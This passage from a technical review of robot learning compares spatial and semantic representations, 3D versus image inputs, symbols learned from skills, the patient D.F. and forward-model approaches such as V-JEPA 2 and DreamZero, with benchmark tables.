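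This could explain why the probes succeed while the robot fails. A probe can detect a faint but consistent signal about the milk, while the part of the network that produces movements may respond mainly to the much stronger signal about the scene. Jiang and colleagues observed the reorganisation and the failures together, but they didn't test whether one causes the other and don't claim to have shown that it does.

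A direct test would be to record π0.5's internal activity in a scene where it correctly picks up the milk, then insert the part related to the object into its activity in a scene where it reaches for the ketchup. If the arm then went for the milk, that would suggest the policy can use this information when the signal is strong enough. If the arm still went for the ketchup, the part of the policy that produces movements might never have learned to respond to the information.

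A robot can therefore hold information without being able to act on it. The same seems to be true of infants, who react to impossible events long before they can use the same knowledge to find a ball. A robot's memory of which cupboard contains the mug would be the kind of representation Clark and Toribio require, but if the robot was trained in a kitchen where the mug was always in one cupboard, it might still open that cupboard when it remembers the mug being in another.

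## What do spatial and semantic representations each contribute?

To hand over a mug by its handle, a robot needs semantic information to identify the handle and spatial information to locate it to within about a centimetre. Semantic information covers what things are, what they are for and how they relate to each other, while spatial information covers position, shape and orientation. A robot can have one without the other. When researchers asked π0.5 for the milk instead of the ketchup, its internal activity still encoded the word "milk", but the policy may never have connected the word with the carton's position on the table.

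### From pixels to positions

An ordinary colour image doesn't record distance, so a small mug near the camera and a large one further away can cover the same pixels. A depth image supplies the missing number, because each of its pixels stores the distance to the surface. Software can then build other spatial representations:

- A point cloud is a list of 3D points on the visible surfaces. A depth image of 640 by 480 pixels gives up to 307,200 points, and policies often keep only a few thousand.
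- A voxel grid divides space into small cubes and marks the ones that contain something.
- Keypoints are a few chosen points, such as the top and bottom of a mug's handle.
- An object pose is an object's position and orientation, which takes only six numbers. It suits rigid objects such as mugs, but a crumpled towel has no single pose.

To turn a pixel into a 3D point, software uses the camera matrix K, whose rows are (f, 0, c_x), (0, f, c_y) and (0, 0, 1). Here f is the focal length in pixels, and (c_x, c_y) is the pixel at the centre of the camera's view. A pixel (u, v) with depth Z corresponds to the point Z K⁻¹(u, v, 1), which works out as:

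X = (u − c_x) Z / f, Y = (v − c_y) Z / f

Suppose f is 600, the central pixel is (320, 240), and the middle of the mug's handle appears at pixel (440, 300) with a depth of 0.8 metres. Then X is 120 × 0.8 / 600 = 0.16 metres and Y is 60 × 0.8 / 600 = 0.08 metres.

These distances are relative to the camera, but the arm needs them relative to its own base. The software therefore rotates the point by R and shifts it by t, which describe how the camera is mounted:

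p_robot = R p_camera + t

Suppose the camera is 85 centimetres above the table and 50 centimetres in front of the robot's base, pointing straight down, with the top of the image facing away from the robot. The handle is then 42 centimetres in front of the base (50 − 8), 16 centimetres to the right, and 5 centimetres above the table (85 − 80).

A one-pixel error would move this point by only 1.3 millimetres. But a depth error of 2 centimetres would put the handle 2 centimetres too high or too low, and a camera tilted one degree more than the software assumes would shift it by about 1.4 centimetres. Either error could make the robot miss a small handle.

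### Equivariance

If the mug moves 10 centimetres to the left, the correct grasp moves 10 centimetres to the left as well. A policy that always behaves this way is equivariant, which in symbols is:

π(g · o) = g · π(o)

Here o is the scene, π(o) is the grasp the policy chooses, and g is a movement such as a shift or a turn. If the scene moves by g, the chosen grasp moves by g too. A category label should be invariant to such movements, since a mug is still a mug wherever it stands.

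Equivariance saves data because one demonstration covers shifted or rotated versions of the same scene. Suppose an ordinary policy can handle a mug within about 5 centimetres and 15 degrees of one it has practised with. To cover a table of 60 by 40 centimetres, it would need demonstrations at 12 angles in each of 24 squares, or 288 in total. A perfectly equivariant policy would need one. The real saving is smaller, because networks interpolate between demonstrations and the arm can't reach every position equally well.

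Developers can build equivariance into a network's design, or get much of it by describing the movement relative to the object instead of the room. The second method works only if the robot can identify which object to use as the reference. The symmetry also has limits. Turning a full mug upside down spills it, unlike turning it around on the table, and a box next to the mug may block a grasp that worked elsewhere.

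*Point Policy* (2025) describes the scene and the robot's actions with keypoints. The policy learned from videos of human hands and succeeded in 106 of 120 real-world trials with familiar objects, while a policy that learned from colour and depth images of the same videos never succeeded. Keypoints on a hand can correspond to keypoints on a gripper even though the two look very different. The comparison gives keypoints an advantage, because a policy trained on images of a robot would not face this difference in appearance. With new objects, Point Policy's success rate ranged from under half to 90%, depending on the task.

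### Comparing 3D and 2D inputs

*No Need for Real 3D* (2025) reports that comparisons from 2024 generally favoured point clouds over images. More recent experiments are less favourable to point clouds. In *StereoPolicy*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained policies on different visual inputs, keeping the action-producing network and training budget the same. Each policy then made 20 attempts at each of five tasks on a real robot arm, including putting toast in a toaster and hanging up cups.

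| Input | Glass cup (of 20) | Other four tasks (of 80) | Total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour images | 1 | 42 | 43 |
| Colour and depth images | 0 | 41 | 41 |
| Point cloud, basic encoder | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Point cloud, DP3 | 0 | 27 | 27 |
| Stereo pairs, simply combined | 1 | 44 | 45 |
| Stereo pairs, StereoPolicy | 3 | 56 | 59 |

The depth camera missed the glass cup, so the cup was absent from the point cloud. But point clouds also did worse on the other four tasks, and DP3, a well-known point-cloud policy, did worse than colour images on most simulated tasks even though depth there was perfect. Poor sensors therefore explain only part of the gap. Another likely cause is that point-cloud networks have much less training data than image networks, which are trained on enormous collections of photographs.

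Han and colleagues' own method uses two cameras side by side and lets the network compare their images. The comparison contains depth information, because a nearby object shifts more between the two images than a distant one:

Z = f B / d

Here B is the distance between the cameras and d is the shift in pixels. With f = 600 and cameras 6 centimetres apart, a shift of 45 pixels means a depth of 0.8 metres, and misjudging the shift by one pixel changes the estimated depth by about 1.7 centimetres. With cameras only 2 centimetres apart, the same mistake would change it by about 5 centimetres. But if the cameras are too far apart, their views overlap less. Han and colleagues found that the best spacing was about 10% of the distance to the object.

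Spatial inputs help more when the camera moves. In *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies*, Nakura, Krishna and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulation with a robot opening a cabinet by a small knob. Their preferred policy, VGP, takes ordinary images as input and uses the calculation above to give each small patch a position in the robot's own coordinates. Its network compares patches, gripper and planned movements by the differences between their positions, so it doesn't matter where the camera is. Each score is how far the robot opened the door, as a percentage of how far the demonstrator opened it.

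| What the policy receives | Fixed cameras | Cameras in random places |
|---|---|---|
| Images, with each patch's place in the image | 59.1 | 39.5 |
| The same, plus the camera's location | 63.6 | 39.5 |
| Point cloud (DP3) | 50.9 | 43.9 |
| Images, with each patch's place in the robot's coordinates | 69.1 | 64.4 |

The point-cloud policy did worse than every image policy when the cameras were fixed. It overtook two of them when the cameras were random, because its input already described the cabinet relative to the robot. Giving an image policy the camera's position didn't help it with random cameras, presumably because it still had to learn the geometry that connects the camera with the robot. VGP calculated that geometry in advance and kept the detail of the images.

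The advantage depends on the task and on accurate measurements. VGP raised the success rate for picking up a can from 68.7% to 96.7%, but its gain on a precise assembly task could have been due to chance. It also needs calibrated cameras and clean depth images, and its performance fell as Nakura and colleagues added noise to the images. These requirements may explain why depth helped Han and colleagues' real robot so much less.

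Leaving out colour can also be useful. *RoboManipBaselines* (2025) reports that DP3, which used colourless points, was unaffected by visual disturbances that clearly hurt an image policy. But without colour, the robot could not tell a blue mug from a white one of the same shape.

### Labels, scene graphs and subgoals

Semantic representations leave out most of this spatial detail. A category label such as "mug" applies to mugs of any size, colour or position, so a rule about mugs can cover one the robot has never seen. Part labels such as "handle" and "rim" apply just as generally to places on an object, and a robot needs them to follow a rule such as "pick up a hot pan by its handle".

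A scene graph adds relations. Each object is a node, and each link between nodes states how two objects are related:

- box —on→ table
- mug —behind→ box
- coffee —in→ mug

From this graph, a planner can work out that it may have to move the box first, and that the coffee will travel with the mug. But the "on" link between the mug and the table is the same whether the mug is in the middle of the table or about to fall off. If the difference matters, someone has to add another relation, such as "near the edge", and decide what distance counts as near.

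Language subgoals, such as π0.5's "pick up the plate", describe the robot's next step rather than the current scene. They break a long task into pieces that resemble the policy's training examples, but the rest of the policy still has to determine the grip and the path.

### Learning symbols from skills

People usually choose a robot's labels and relations, and they may choose badly. A robot could have a symbol for the colour of a cupboard door but none for whether the door is open far enough to reach inside. In *From Skills to Symbols*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) derived the symbols a robot needs for planning from the robot's skills.

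They treat a symbol as the name of a set of physical states. "The robot is at the table", for instance, names every position close enough to count. For each skill, the robot needs to represent the states in which the skill can start, and to work out the states in which it may end. A plan of two skills is certain to be executable if and only if:

Z ⊆ I₁ and Z₁ ⊆ I₂

Z is the set of states the robot may be in initially, and Z₁ contains every state the first skill may lead to. I₁ and I₂ are the sets of states from which the first and second skills can start. A ⊆ B means that every state in A is also in B.

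Suppose a robot has to fetch a mug from a cupboard. Its first skill opens the door, and can start when the door is closed. Its second skill takes out the mug, and can start when the door is open at least 60 degrees. If the first skill always leaves the door open between 70 and 95 degrees, the second skill can always start, so the plan is sound. If the first skill can leave the door anywhere between 50 and 95 degrees, the plan is not sound, because the gripper may not fit through the gap.

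The second plan would still often work. If all angles between 50 and 95 degrees were equally likely, the robot could start the second skill in 78% of attempts (35/45). Konidaris and colleagues therefore also give a version that replaces sets with probabilities and calculates how likely a plan is to succeed.

In this example, "open" means "open by at least 60 degrees", because the second skill depends on that boundary. A robot with a slimmer gripper would need a different boundary, so the symbols depend on the robot's body, much as affordances do.

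If a robot has skills for approaching a key, picking it up, approaching a lock and opening the lock, it can plan using only four yes-or-no facts: whether it is near the key, holds the key, is beside the lock, and has opened the lock. The skills handle the other details, so planning involves at most 16 combinations of these facts, whether the robot is a dot on a small grid or a real machine with cameras and joints.

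Konidaris and colleagues also tested the idea on a real mobile robot, which learned its symbols from point clouds, its location on a map and its joint angles. One symbol indicated that a cupboard door was open, and the robot needed this symbol to determine whether it could pick up a bottle inside.

The method assumes that the robot already has its skills, and it works best when a skill's result hardly depends on where the skill began. "Walk through the door you are facing" leads to different rooms from different starting points, so the robot would have to treat it as a separate skill for each door. The symbols in these experiments described particular things, and the researchers left symbols that apply to any door for later work.

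A robot also can't learn everything people care about from its skills. If a gripper can lift hot and cold mugs equally well, lifting doesn't require a symbol for "hot". The robot would get that symbol only if somebody included temperature in the goal, so common-sense knowledge of what people want still has to come from a source other than its skills.

### Removing spatial information from AMP1

AMP1 allows a more direct comparison of images, measurements and words because its inputs can be removed without retraining. Bagherieh and colleagues removed them step by step on RoboLab-120, with Claude Opus 5.5 in control.

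| What the model receives | Success |
|---|---|
| Images, depth, calibration and 3D scene model | 82.8% |
| Images, depth and calibration | 81.9% |
| Images and calibration | 81.1% |
| Images alone | 75.8% |
| Text descriptions instead of images | 36.8% |

The model reconstructed most of the missing geometry. When it had no depth data, it found the same spot in images from different cameras and calculated where the lines of sight crossed. If the cameras weren't calibrated, it first had to estimate their properties, which it did most reliably for the wrist camera.

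In one episode, the model moved the gripper to several known positions, matched details across the images and searched for the camera properties that fitted all the matches. Its first estimate put the camera 2.8 metres from its real mounting point. The model traced the error to having shifted and turned the gripper without tilting it, which left one distance undetermined, so it took two more images with the gripper tilted. It used 16 of the episode's 44 calls before trying to grasp anything. Restricting the model to images raised the average number of calls per attempt from 34.8 to 53.5.

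Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, a weaker model, couldn't compensate when given only images. It fell from 51.6% with full input to 10.7% with images alone, and its number of calls hardly rose. Whether a robot needs a depth sensor therefore depends partly on how well the rest of the system can do geometry.

The last row of the table comes closest to testing semantic information on its own. A second copy of Opus 5.5 described the camera images in words, which halved the success rate compared with images alone. Descriptions can name the objects and give their left-to-right order, but they tend to omit details such as whether the gripper is lined up with the banana. The describing model was as capable as the controlling one, so poor recognition is unlikely to explain the drop.

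### Can a trained policy recover geometry by itself?

AMP1 can stop and calculate, but a VLA has to extract geometry from images within a fraction of a second. In *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how much depth information NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.5 contains by training a probe, a simple network, to predict depth in photographs of rooms from GR00T's internal activity. They did the same for VGGT, a network designed to reconstruct 3D scenes from ordinary images.

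The typical depth error was 0.73 metres for GR00T and 0.41 metres for VGGT. Feeding VGGT's features into GR00T reduced the error to 0.44 metres. These errors are far too large for grasping because they were measured across whole rooms, but they show that GR00T retained much less depth information than VGGT.

Adding this information hardly improved the robot's success rate at first. On eight simulated kitchen tasks with three cameras, ordinary GR00T succeeded in 71.7% of attempts and the version with VGGT in 69.7%, a difference that could easily be chance. On a real humanoid robot, the hand reached the object in 84% of attempts with the added features, up from 58%, but overall success rose only from 22% to 28% because the robot often failed later in the task.

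The extra features helped more in two situations. When the team first trained the combined model on all eight kitchen tasks, it did better than GR00T, even when GR00T had the same additional training. The combined model also did better with only one camera, 21.5% against 17.2%. Several cameras may already let a policy infer much of the geometry it needs, as stereo pairs did for Han and colleagues. Both models did much worse with one camera, which supports this, though extra cameras also show things the first can't see.

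Adding geometry may weaken a model's semantic knowledge. *QDepth-VLA* (2025) warns that mixing 3D features directly into a VLM can disrupt the links it has learned between images and words. It instead trains the policy to predict depth as an extra task, so the model still receives the kind of images it was trained on.

### Pretrained visual features

Most policies start with a vision encoder pretrained on other images, rather than with a point cloud or a list of labels. The encoder's output mixes spatial and semantic information in proportions that nobody chose directly.

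*Where are we in the search for an Artificial Visual Cortex* (Majumdar, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) compared existing visual encoders on 17 tasks, including walking, navigation and manipulation, and found that none was best on all of them. R3M, which learned from videos of people handling things, did best on three groups of tasks that included manipulation with an arm and a humanlike hand. CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, was best at finding a named kind of object in a building. The team then trained a new encoder, VC-1, on more than 4,000 hours of first-person video and other images. It had the best average score, by 1.2 points, but it wasn't best on every task either.

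*What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?* (Burns, Witzel and colleagues, 2023) tested 15 encoders under new lighting, new textures and added objects. Encoders designed for manipulation did well in familiar scenes, but the best of them ranked only seventh overall. Among vision transformers, a common type of encoder, the best predictor of robustness was how closely the network's attention followed the outlines of objects. If an encoder separates a mug from its background, a new tablecloth is less likely to affect the policy's actions.

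Later results confirm that no encoder is best at everything. *HIVE-Bench* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 encoders on two sets of two-handed tasks, using the same action-producing network with each. DepthVLM, a VLM trained to estimate depth, came first on one set with 53.7% and sixteenth on the other with 18.5%. The correlation between the encoders' rankings on the two sets was only 0.43.

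The clearest finding was that policies benefit from detail about where objects are. These encoders divide an image into small patches and produce a list of numbers for each. When Liang and colleagues averaged the patches of each image into a single list, the success rate with the encoder DINOv2 fell from 32.3% to 9.9%. An average can still show that the scene contains a mug, but it loses much of the detail about where the mug is. Burns and colleagues gave each policy a single summary of the image, so their rankings may not apply to policies that use every patch.

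HIVE-Bench also casts doubt on using a simple test to choose an encoder. Scores for recognising objects or estimating depth didn't reliably predict success. A better predictor was how well a small network could infer the robot's command from the encoder's output at two moments, but it also failed to identify the best encoder. Adapting the encoder to the robot's task improved all ten combinations tested. This fits the result in VLM4VLA, where freezing the vision encoder greatly reduced performance.

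Training on language may leave an encoder with less spatial detail. *Patch Policy* (2026) suggests this to explain its finding that DINOv2, which learned from images alone, suited robots better than SigLIP 2, which learned to match images with text. HIVE-Bench supports this explanation only weakly. SigLIP 2 came fairly close to DINOv2 on both sets of tasks, and three VLMs took the top places on one of them, so learning from language doesn't seem to prevent a model from learning useful geometry.

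### Patient D.F. and the two visual pathways

Neuroscientists also have evidence that a person can reach for an object accurately without being able to recognise it by its shape. In 1988, carbon monoxide poisoning damaged the brain of a woman known as D.F. She could no longer recognise objects by their shape, although she could still identify many of them by touch or colour. Goodale, Milner and colleagues described her in *A neurological dissociation between perceiving objects and grasping them* (1991). She did badly when they asked her to turn a card to match the angle of a slot, but when they asked her to post the card through the slot, she turned it correctly as she reached. She couldn't show with her fingers how wide a block was, but her grip opened to suit its width when she picked it up.

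Goodale and Milner proposed that the brain has two visual pathways. The ventral pathway, along the lower side of the brain, supports recognition, and the dorsal pathway, which runs towards the top, guides movement. Patients with optic ataxia, usually caused by damage to the dorsal pathway, can often describe an object but reach for it inaccurately.

Critics doubt that the split is so clean. In 2012, Thomas Schenk used a mirror so that D.F. never touched the object she saw, and reported that her grip no longer matched its width. She may therefore have relied partly on touch from earlier trials. Goodale's group replied that her grip still adjusted to the object she saw when every reach ended on an object of constant width, even though touch then gave her no information about the width of the one she saw. Also in 2012, Marc Himmelbach and colleagues compared D.F. with a larger group of healthy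 people and found that some of her movements were less normal than earlier reports had suggested. She also has some damage outside the ventral pathway, and the two pathways exchange information in healthy brains.

Goodale and Milner's theory distinguishes the pathways by how vision is used rather than by the kind of information, so they don't correspond neatly to spatial and semantic representations either. D.F. knew what a screwdriver was for but had lost conscious perception of shape, which is spatial.

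Her mistakes with tools are more relevant to robots. In *Sight Unseen* (2004), Goodale and Milner describe how she would reach for a screwdriver whose handle pointed away from her. She gripped the nearer end skilfully, then had to turn the tool round to hold it properly. She could adjust her hand to the screwdriver's size and angle, but to choose the handle she would have had to recognise it first.

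Healthy people can make a similar mistake. Creem and Proffitt (2001), in *Grasping Objects by Their Handles*, asked people to pick up household tools whose handles faced away from them. They usually reached round for the handle, but did so less often while doing a memory task with words. A visual and spatial task interfered much less. Choosing a suitable part to hold seems to draw on semantic knowledge, even when the movement itself is easy.

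### When the two have to meet

A robot can manage with mostly spatial information when somebody has already selected the object. In Nakura and colleagues' cabinet test, DP3 received only the points that belonged to the cabinet, so it did not have to identify which object to open. Mostly semantic information can be enough when reliable skills handle the movement, as in the key-and-lock example.

To follow a request such as "pick up the hot pan by the handle", a robot needs both semantic and spatial information about the same place. It has to connect the word "handle" with certain pixels, and those pixels with a position its gripper can reach. In the mug example, a VLM could mark pixel (440, 300) as the handle, and the camera calculation would put that point 42 centimetres in front of the robot and 16 centimetres to the right. TiPToP combines a VLM with 3D reconstruction in roughly this way.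 To grasp the handle, the robot also has to find an angle at which its fingers fit.

Other systems attach semantic features to many points. *FP3* (2025) describes a family of methods that project image features into 3D space. *Large Pre-Trained Models for Bimanual Manipulation in 3D* (2025) places information from DINOv2 in a voxel grid for a two-armed robot, and describes earlier work that used similar features to find matching keypoints on different kinds of object. If a point on a mug's handle has similar features to a point on a jug's handle, a robot may be able to transfer the grasp without a word for either.

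Spatial and semantic information can also correct each other. A depth camera may miss a glass cup, but a robot that recognises the cup in a colour image could infer that something solid is there. A recognition system may classify a picture of a mug on a poster as a real mug, but depth measurements would show that there is nothing to pick up.

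## Does learning to predict what happens next help a robot generalise?

Spatial and semantic representations describe a scene as it is now. To push a mug onto a coaster, a robot also has to allow for what will happen when its gripper touches the mug. Some roboticists think learning to predict such effects is the best way to get skills that work in new places, because mugs slide much the same way in every kitchen.

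### Planning with a forward model

A forward model predicts the next state of the world, s′, from the present state s and an action a:

s′ = f(s, a)

With a forward model and a goal, a robot can plan as follows:

- It imagines several sequences of actions and uses f to predict where each one leads.
- It scores each predicted end state by its distance from the goal.
- It carries out the first action of the best sequence.
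- It looks at the result and plans again from there.

Suppose a mug has to move 10 centimetres to reach a coaster. Before each push, the gripper stops 1 centimetre short of the mug, so a push of a centimetres moves the mug a − 1 centimetres. If x is how far the mug has already moved, the model is f(x, a) = x + a − 1. The robot compares three pairs of pushes:

| Pushes | Predicted position of the mug | Distance from the goal |
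|---|---|---|
| 4 cm, then 4 cm | 6 cm | 4 cm |
| 8 cm, then 4 cm | 10 cm | 0 cm |
| 8 cm, then 8 cm | 14 cm | 4 cm |

The robot makes the first push of the best pair, but the mug slides to 8 centimetres instead of 7. If the robot carried on with its plan, the mug would end up 1 centimetre beyond the goal. The robot looks again after this push, so it can shorten the next one to 3 centimetres.

The coaster doesn't appear in f, so the same model would work for pushing the mug towards the sink, whereas an imitation policy might need new demonstrations. But the model itself has to generalise. If it learned only from empty mugs, its predictions may be wrong for a full one.

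Planning can also take a lot of computation. With ten possible pushes at each step, there are a million sequences of six pushes. Planners therefore often try a random sample, keep the best sequences and sample again near those.

### Internal models of the arm

People seem to use forward models to control their own bodies. In *An Internal Model for Sensorimotor Integration* (1995), Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan asked people to look at one hand, move it in the dark, and then indicate where they thought it was. People overestimated how far the hand had moved. The error grew for about the first second of movement and then shrank.

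The researchers reproduced this pattern with a model that combines prediction and sensation:

estimate = prediction + K × (sensation − prediction)

K is the weight on sensation. If the forward model predicts that the hand has moved 22 centimetres, the sensory estimate is 18, and K is 0.25, the combined estimate is 21. On this account, people rely at first on a slightly inaccurate prediction, because they have just seen where the hand started, and then correct it as more sensation comes in. Neither prediction nor sensation alone would explain why the error rises and then falls.

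In Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi's *Adaptive Representation of Dynamics during Learning of a Motor Task* (1994), people reached for targets while holding the handle of a robot arm, which pushed on the hand with a force that depended on the hand's velocity. Their hand paths were badly bent at first but became nearly straight with practice. When the robot unexpectedly stopped pushing, the paths bent in the opposite direction. Stiffening the arm wouldn't have caused this, so people must have learned to anticipate the force and cancel it.

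The correction partly carried over to new movements. People who had practised in one part of the workspace also made corrections in another, where they had never felt the force. These corrections fitted a force tied to the movement of the joints better than one tied to directions in the room. However, Gandolfo, Mussa-Ivaldi and Bizzi reported in *Motor Learning by Field Approximation* (1996) that the correction faded quickly with distance from where people had felt the force.

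So even in people, practice with one force doesn't produce a general understanding of forces. The bent paths also don't prove that people used a forward model, because an inverse model, which works out the command needed for a desired movement, would have the same effect. These experiments concern a person's own arm, and psychologists still dispute whether people simulate the behaviour of other objects.

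### The case for prediction

The main argument for training robots to predict is that it gives them much more to learn from. A robot action typically consists of seven or eight numbers, while a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains nearly 200,000. To predict the next image, a network has to capture some physical regularities, such as that a mug moves when pushed and falls when unsupported. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a related argument that a VLA's only training signal about physics comes from robot actions, because its vision-language model learned from images and text.

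Video is also plentiful, and a network can learn to predict it without data on the commands a robot would need. But most of the 200,000 numbers have nothing to do with the task. A network that predicts pixels has to predict the reflections on the mug and the pattern on the tablecloth, which may affect its training error more than a small gap between the gripper and the handle.

Researchers have therefore tried other targets. A network can predict learned features, the lists of numbers that an encoder produces from an image. This lets it ignore details that are hard to predict, but it may also lose details needed for a grasp. A network can also predict object masks, which mark the pixels that belong to each object. Masks keep outlines and positions but leave out texture and lighting, and a full mug can have the same mask as an empty one.

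### Predicting learned features: V-JEPA 2

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a network on over a million hours of internet video to predict the features of hidden parts of each video. The network could solve this task trivially by giving every image the same features, which would make every prediction correct but useless. To prevent this, they took the target features from a slowly changing copy of the encoder and didn't let the prediction error adjust that copy directly.

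The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a forward model, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of robot video from DROID. It learned to predict the features of the next image from the current features, the gripper's position and the action. Training used no rewards or task descriptions, and the videos included failed attempts.

The robot receives a picture of the goal and searches for the actions whose predicted features are closest to the picture's features:

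a* = argmin ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

P is the forward model, z stands for the current image features, s is the gripper's state, and the double bars denote the total difference between two lists of features. The robot carries out only the first action before it plans again.

Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that don't appear in DROID. They compared it with Octo, a policy pretrained on over a million robot demonstrations and fine-tuned on all of DROID. The table shows the average results across both laboratories, with ten trials in each.

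| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

This is good evidence that a forward model can transfer to a new room with little robot data. But for the pick-and-place tasks, people solved part of the planning problem by supplying pictures of the object in the gripper, near its destination and in its final place. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

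Planning with learned features was much faster than planning with a video generator. In one laboratory, Assran and colleagues compared their model, V-JEPA 2-AC, with Cosmos, an NVIDIA video model that they had also fine-tuned on DROID. Choosing each action took four minutes with Cosmos and 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2-AC. Cosmos never completed the pick-and-place tasks, although its original training included 20 million hours of video, so more video is not enough by itself. The comparison isn't entirely fair to pixel prediction, though, because the Cosmos planner considered only a tenth as many candidate actions in each round.

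### Predicting video: DreamZero

DreamZero avoids this search by generating a video and the matching actions together. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, built it from a video generator with 14 billion parameters. They describe the combined prediction as a product of two parts:

p(video, actions | o, l) = p(video | o, l) × p(actions | o, video)

Here o is what the robot has seen and l is the instruction. The first part predicts how the scene will change, and the second determines which commands would produce it. Once the predicted video shows the gripper closing on a handle, finding the commands should be easier than learning the whole task from demonstrations. After each chunk of movement, real images replace the predicted ones, so errors in the video don't keep building up.

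The researchers trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of demonstrations, collected with a two-armed robot in 22 environments. They trained two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, on the same data, though both had already trained on thousands of hours from other robots. All tests used new environments and objects. On familiar tasks, DreamZero completed an average of 62.2% of the task, compared with 27.4% for the better VLA. On ten tasks absent from the 500 hours, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, the averages were 39.5% and 16.3%.

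These scores include credit for partial progress. In a separate test on a single arm, with 20 tasks whose verbs don't occur in DROID, DreamZero averaged 49% progress but fully succeeded in only 9 of 40 attempts (22.5%). π0.5 succeeded in 3 of 40 (7.5%) and GR00T N1.6 in 5 of 40 (12.5%).

Most of DreamZero's failures began with an incorrect video prediction, which the robot then followed accurately. This suggests that its actions depend on its predictions, although a stronger test would be to change the predicted video and see whether the movement changes too. Video quality also seemed to matter in a comparison of model sizes. After the same amount of training, a 5-billion-parameter version averaged 21% on simple pick-and-place tasks, and the 14-billion-parameter version averaged 50%.

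DreamZero could also learn from video that had no record of commands. Training on twelve minutes of video of people performing nine of the new tasks raised its average progress on them from 38.3% to 54.3%. The standard errors were 7.6 and 10.4 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The tasks were also no longer entirely new to the model, since its training now included video of people doing them.

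### Predicting masks: Mask World Model

Lou, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Mask World Model*, trained a video network to predict masks of the robot and the relevant objects, using training masks produced by separate software. They then trained the network to output actions, using the error in those actions to further adjust its internal features. The finished policy uses ordinary camera images and needs no masks.

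They compared it with π0 and with GE-Act, a WAM that predicts colour video. They trained each policy on 50 demonstrations per task and tested it on a real arm in four tasks, including pouring water and putting a pen in a drawer. Each figure comes from 80 trials.

| Condition | GE-Act | π0 | Mask World Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 23.8% | 38.8% | 67.5% |
| New tablecloth | 3.8% | 13.8% | 27.5% |
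| New lighting | 18.8% | 17.5% | 56.3% |
| New object colours | 15.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |

Mask World Model did best in every condition, but its success rate still fell by more than half with a new tablecloth. Averaged over the three changes, it kept 62% of its original success rate, compared with 53% for GE-Act and 49% for π0. Much of its advantage therefore existed before anything was changed.

Masks were also not always better than colour images when the designs were more alike. On LIBERO, systems that first generated a future and then inferred actions from it succeeded 67.5% of the time with colour images and 81.0% with masks. But when the policy used the network's internal features instead of a finished prediction, the colour version scored 91.9% and the mask version 91.8%. The paper's text describes the mask result as a gain from 87.3%, but its results table lists 91.9% for the colour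 version, which matches the average of the four task sets. Masks seem to have helped mainly by making the generated future easier to use.

### Does the robot have to imagine the future while it acts?

A policy might benefit from prediction during training even if it makes no predictions later. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fast-WAM* with several versions of one model, which all started from the same video generator and used the same robot data.

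| Version | RoboTwin 2.0 | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts video in training only | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Generates video and actions together | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Generates video first, then actions | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| Never trains on predicting the robot video | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Training the robot to predict video helped, but generating video at run time made almost no difference. On a real towel-folding task, the version trained without video prediction succeeded 10% of the time, far less often than the others. Skipping video generation at run time cut the computing time for each chunk from 810 milliseconds to 190.

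However, all these tests resembled the training conditions. *iWAM* (2026) found that Fast-WAM matched the video-first version on familiar tasks but did much worse on new tasks and in new environments. Generating the video first may therefore matter most when the robot's training included nothing similar. *iWAM* trains a network to extract the useful information in one step, without producing the whole video, with the aim of keeping this benefit while using less computation.

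### How WAMs and VLAs cope with change

If prediction teaches a robot general physical regularities, WAMs should cope better with change than VLAs. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?*, compared them on altered versions of the RoboTwin 2.0 tasks. These are the results for π0.5 and LingBot-VA, a WAM:

| Change | π0.5 | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|
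| None | 78.4% | 92.1% |
| Lighting | 49.6% | 89.0% |
| Extra objects | 56.8% | 87.9% |
| Image noise | 64.9% | 80.9% |
| Robot's starting pose | 27.6% | 36.2% |
| Camera viewpoint | 45.6% | 28.9% |

LingBot-VA was hardly affected by lighting or extra objects but did badly when the camera position or the arm's starting position changed. A network can learn from video how a scene will change without learning where things are in the robot's own coordinates. V-JEPA 2-AC's sensitivity to camera position suggests the same weakness.

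The ranking changed on LIBERO-Plus, where π0.5 scored 85.7% and Cosmos-Policy, the best WAM that Zhang and colleagues tested, scored 82.2%. *Faster-WAM* (2026) lists LingBot-VA at only 69.5%. Cosmos-Policy came close to π0.5 without its large-scale robot training, which suggests that learning from video can replace some robot data. However, the WAMs in the study took at least 4.8 times as long as π0.5 to compute each chunk.

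*OpenWAM* (2026) tested a wider set of benchmarks and found less support for prediction. WAMs did better than VLAs in conditions like those in training but worse outside them, and enough varied training data could make up for either model's weakness. These results are hard to reconcile with DreamZero's, but the models differ in so many ways besides prediction that neither study can establish whether prediction helps a robot generalise.

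Clutter is still a problem for WAMs. LingBot-VA tolerated extra objects in RoboTwin, but it had trained on those tasks, including many demonstrations in randomised scenes. DreamZero did badly in the crowded scenes of MolmoSpaces-CommonSense, where objects crowded around the target in tasks it hadn't practised.

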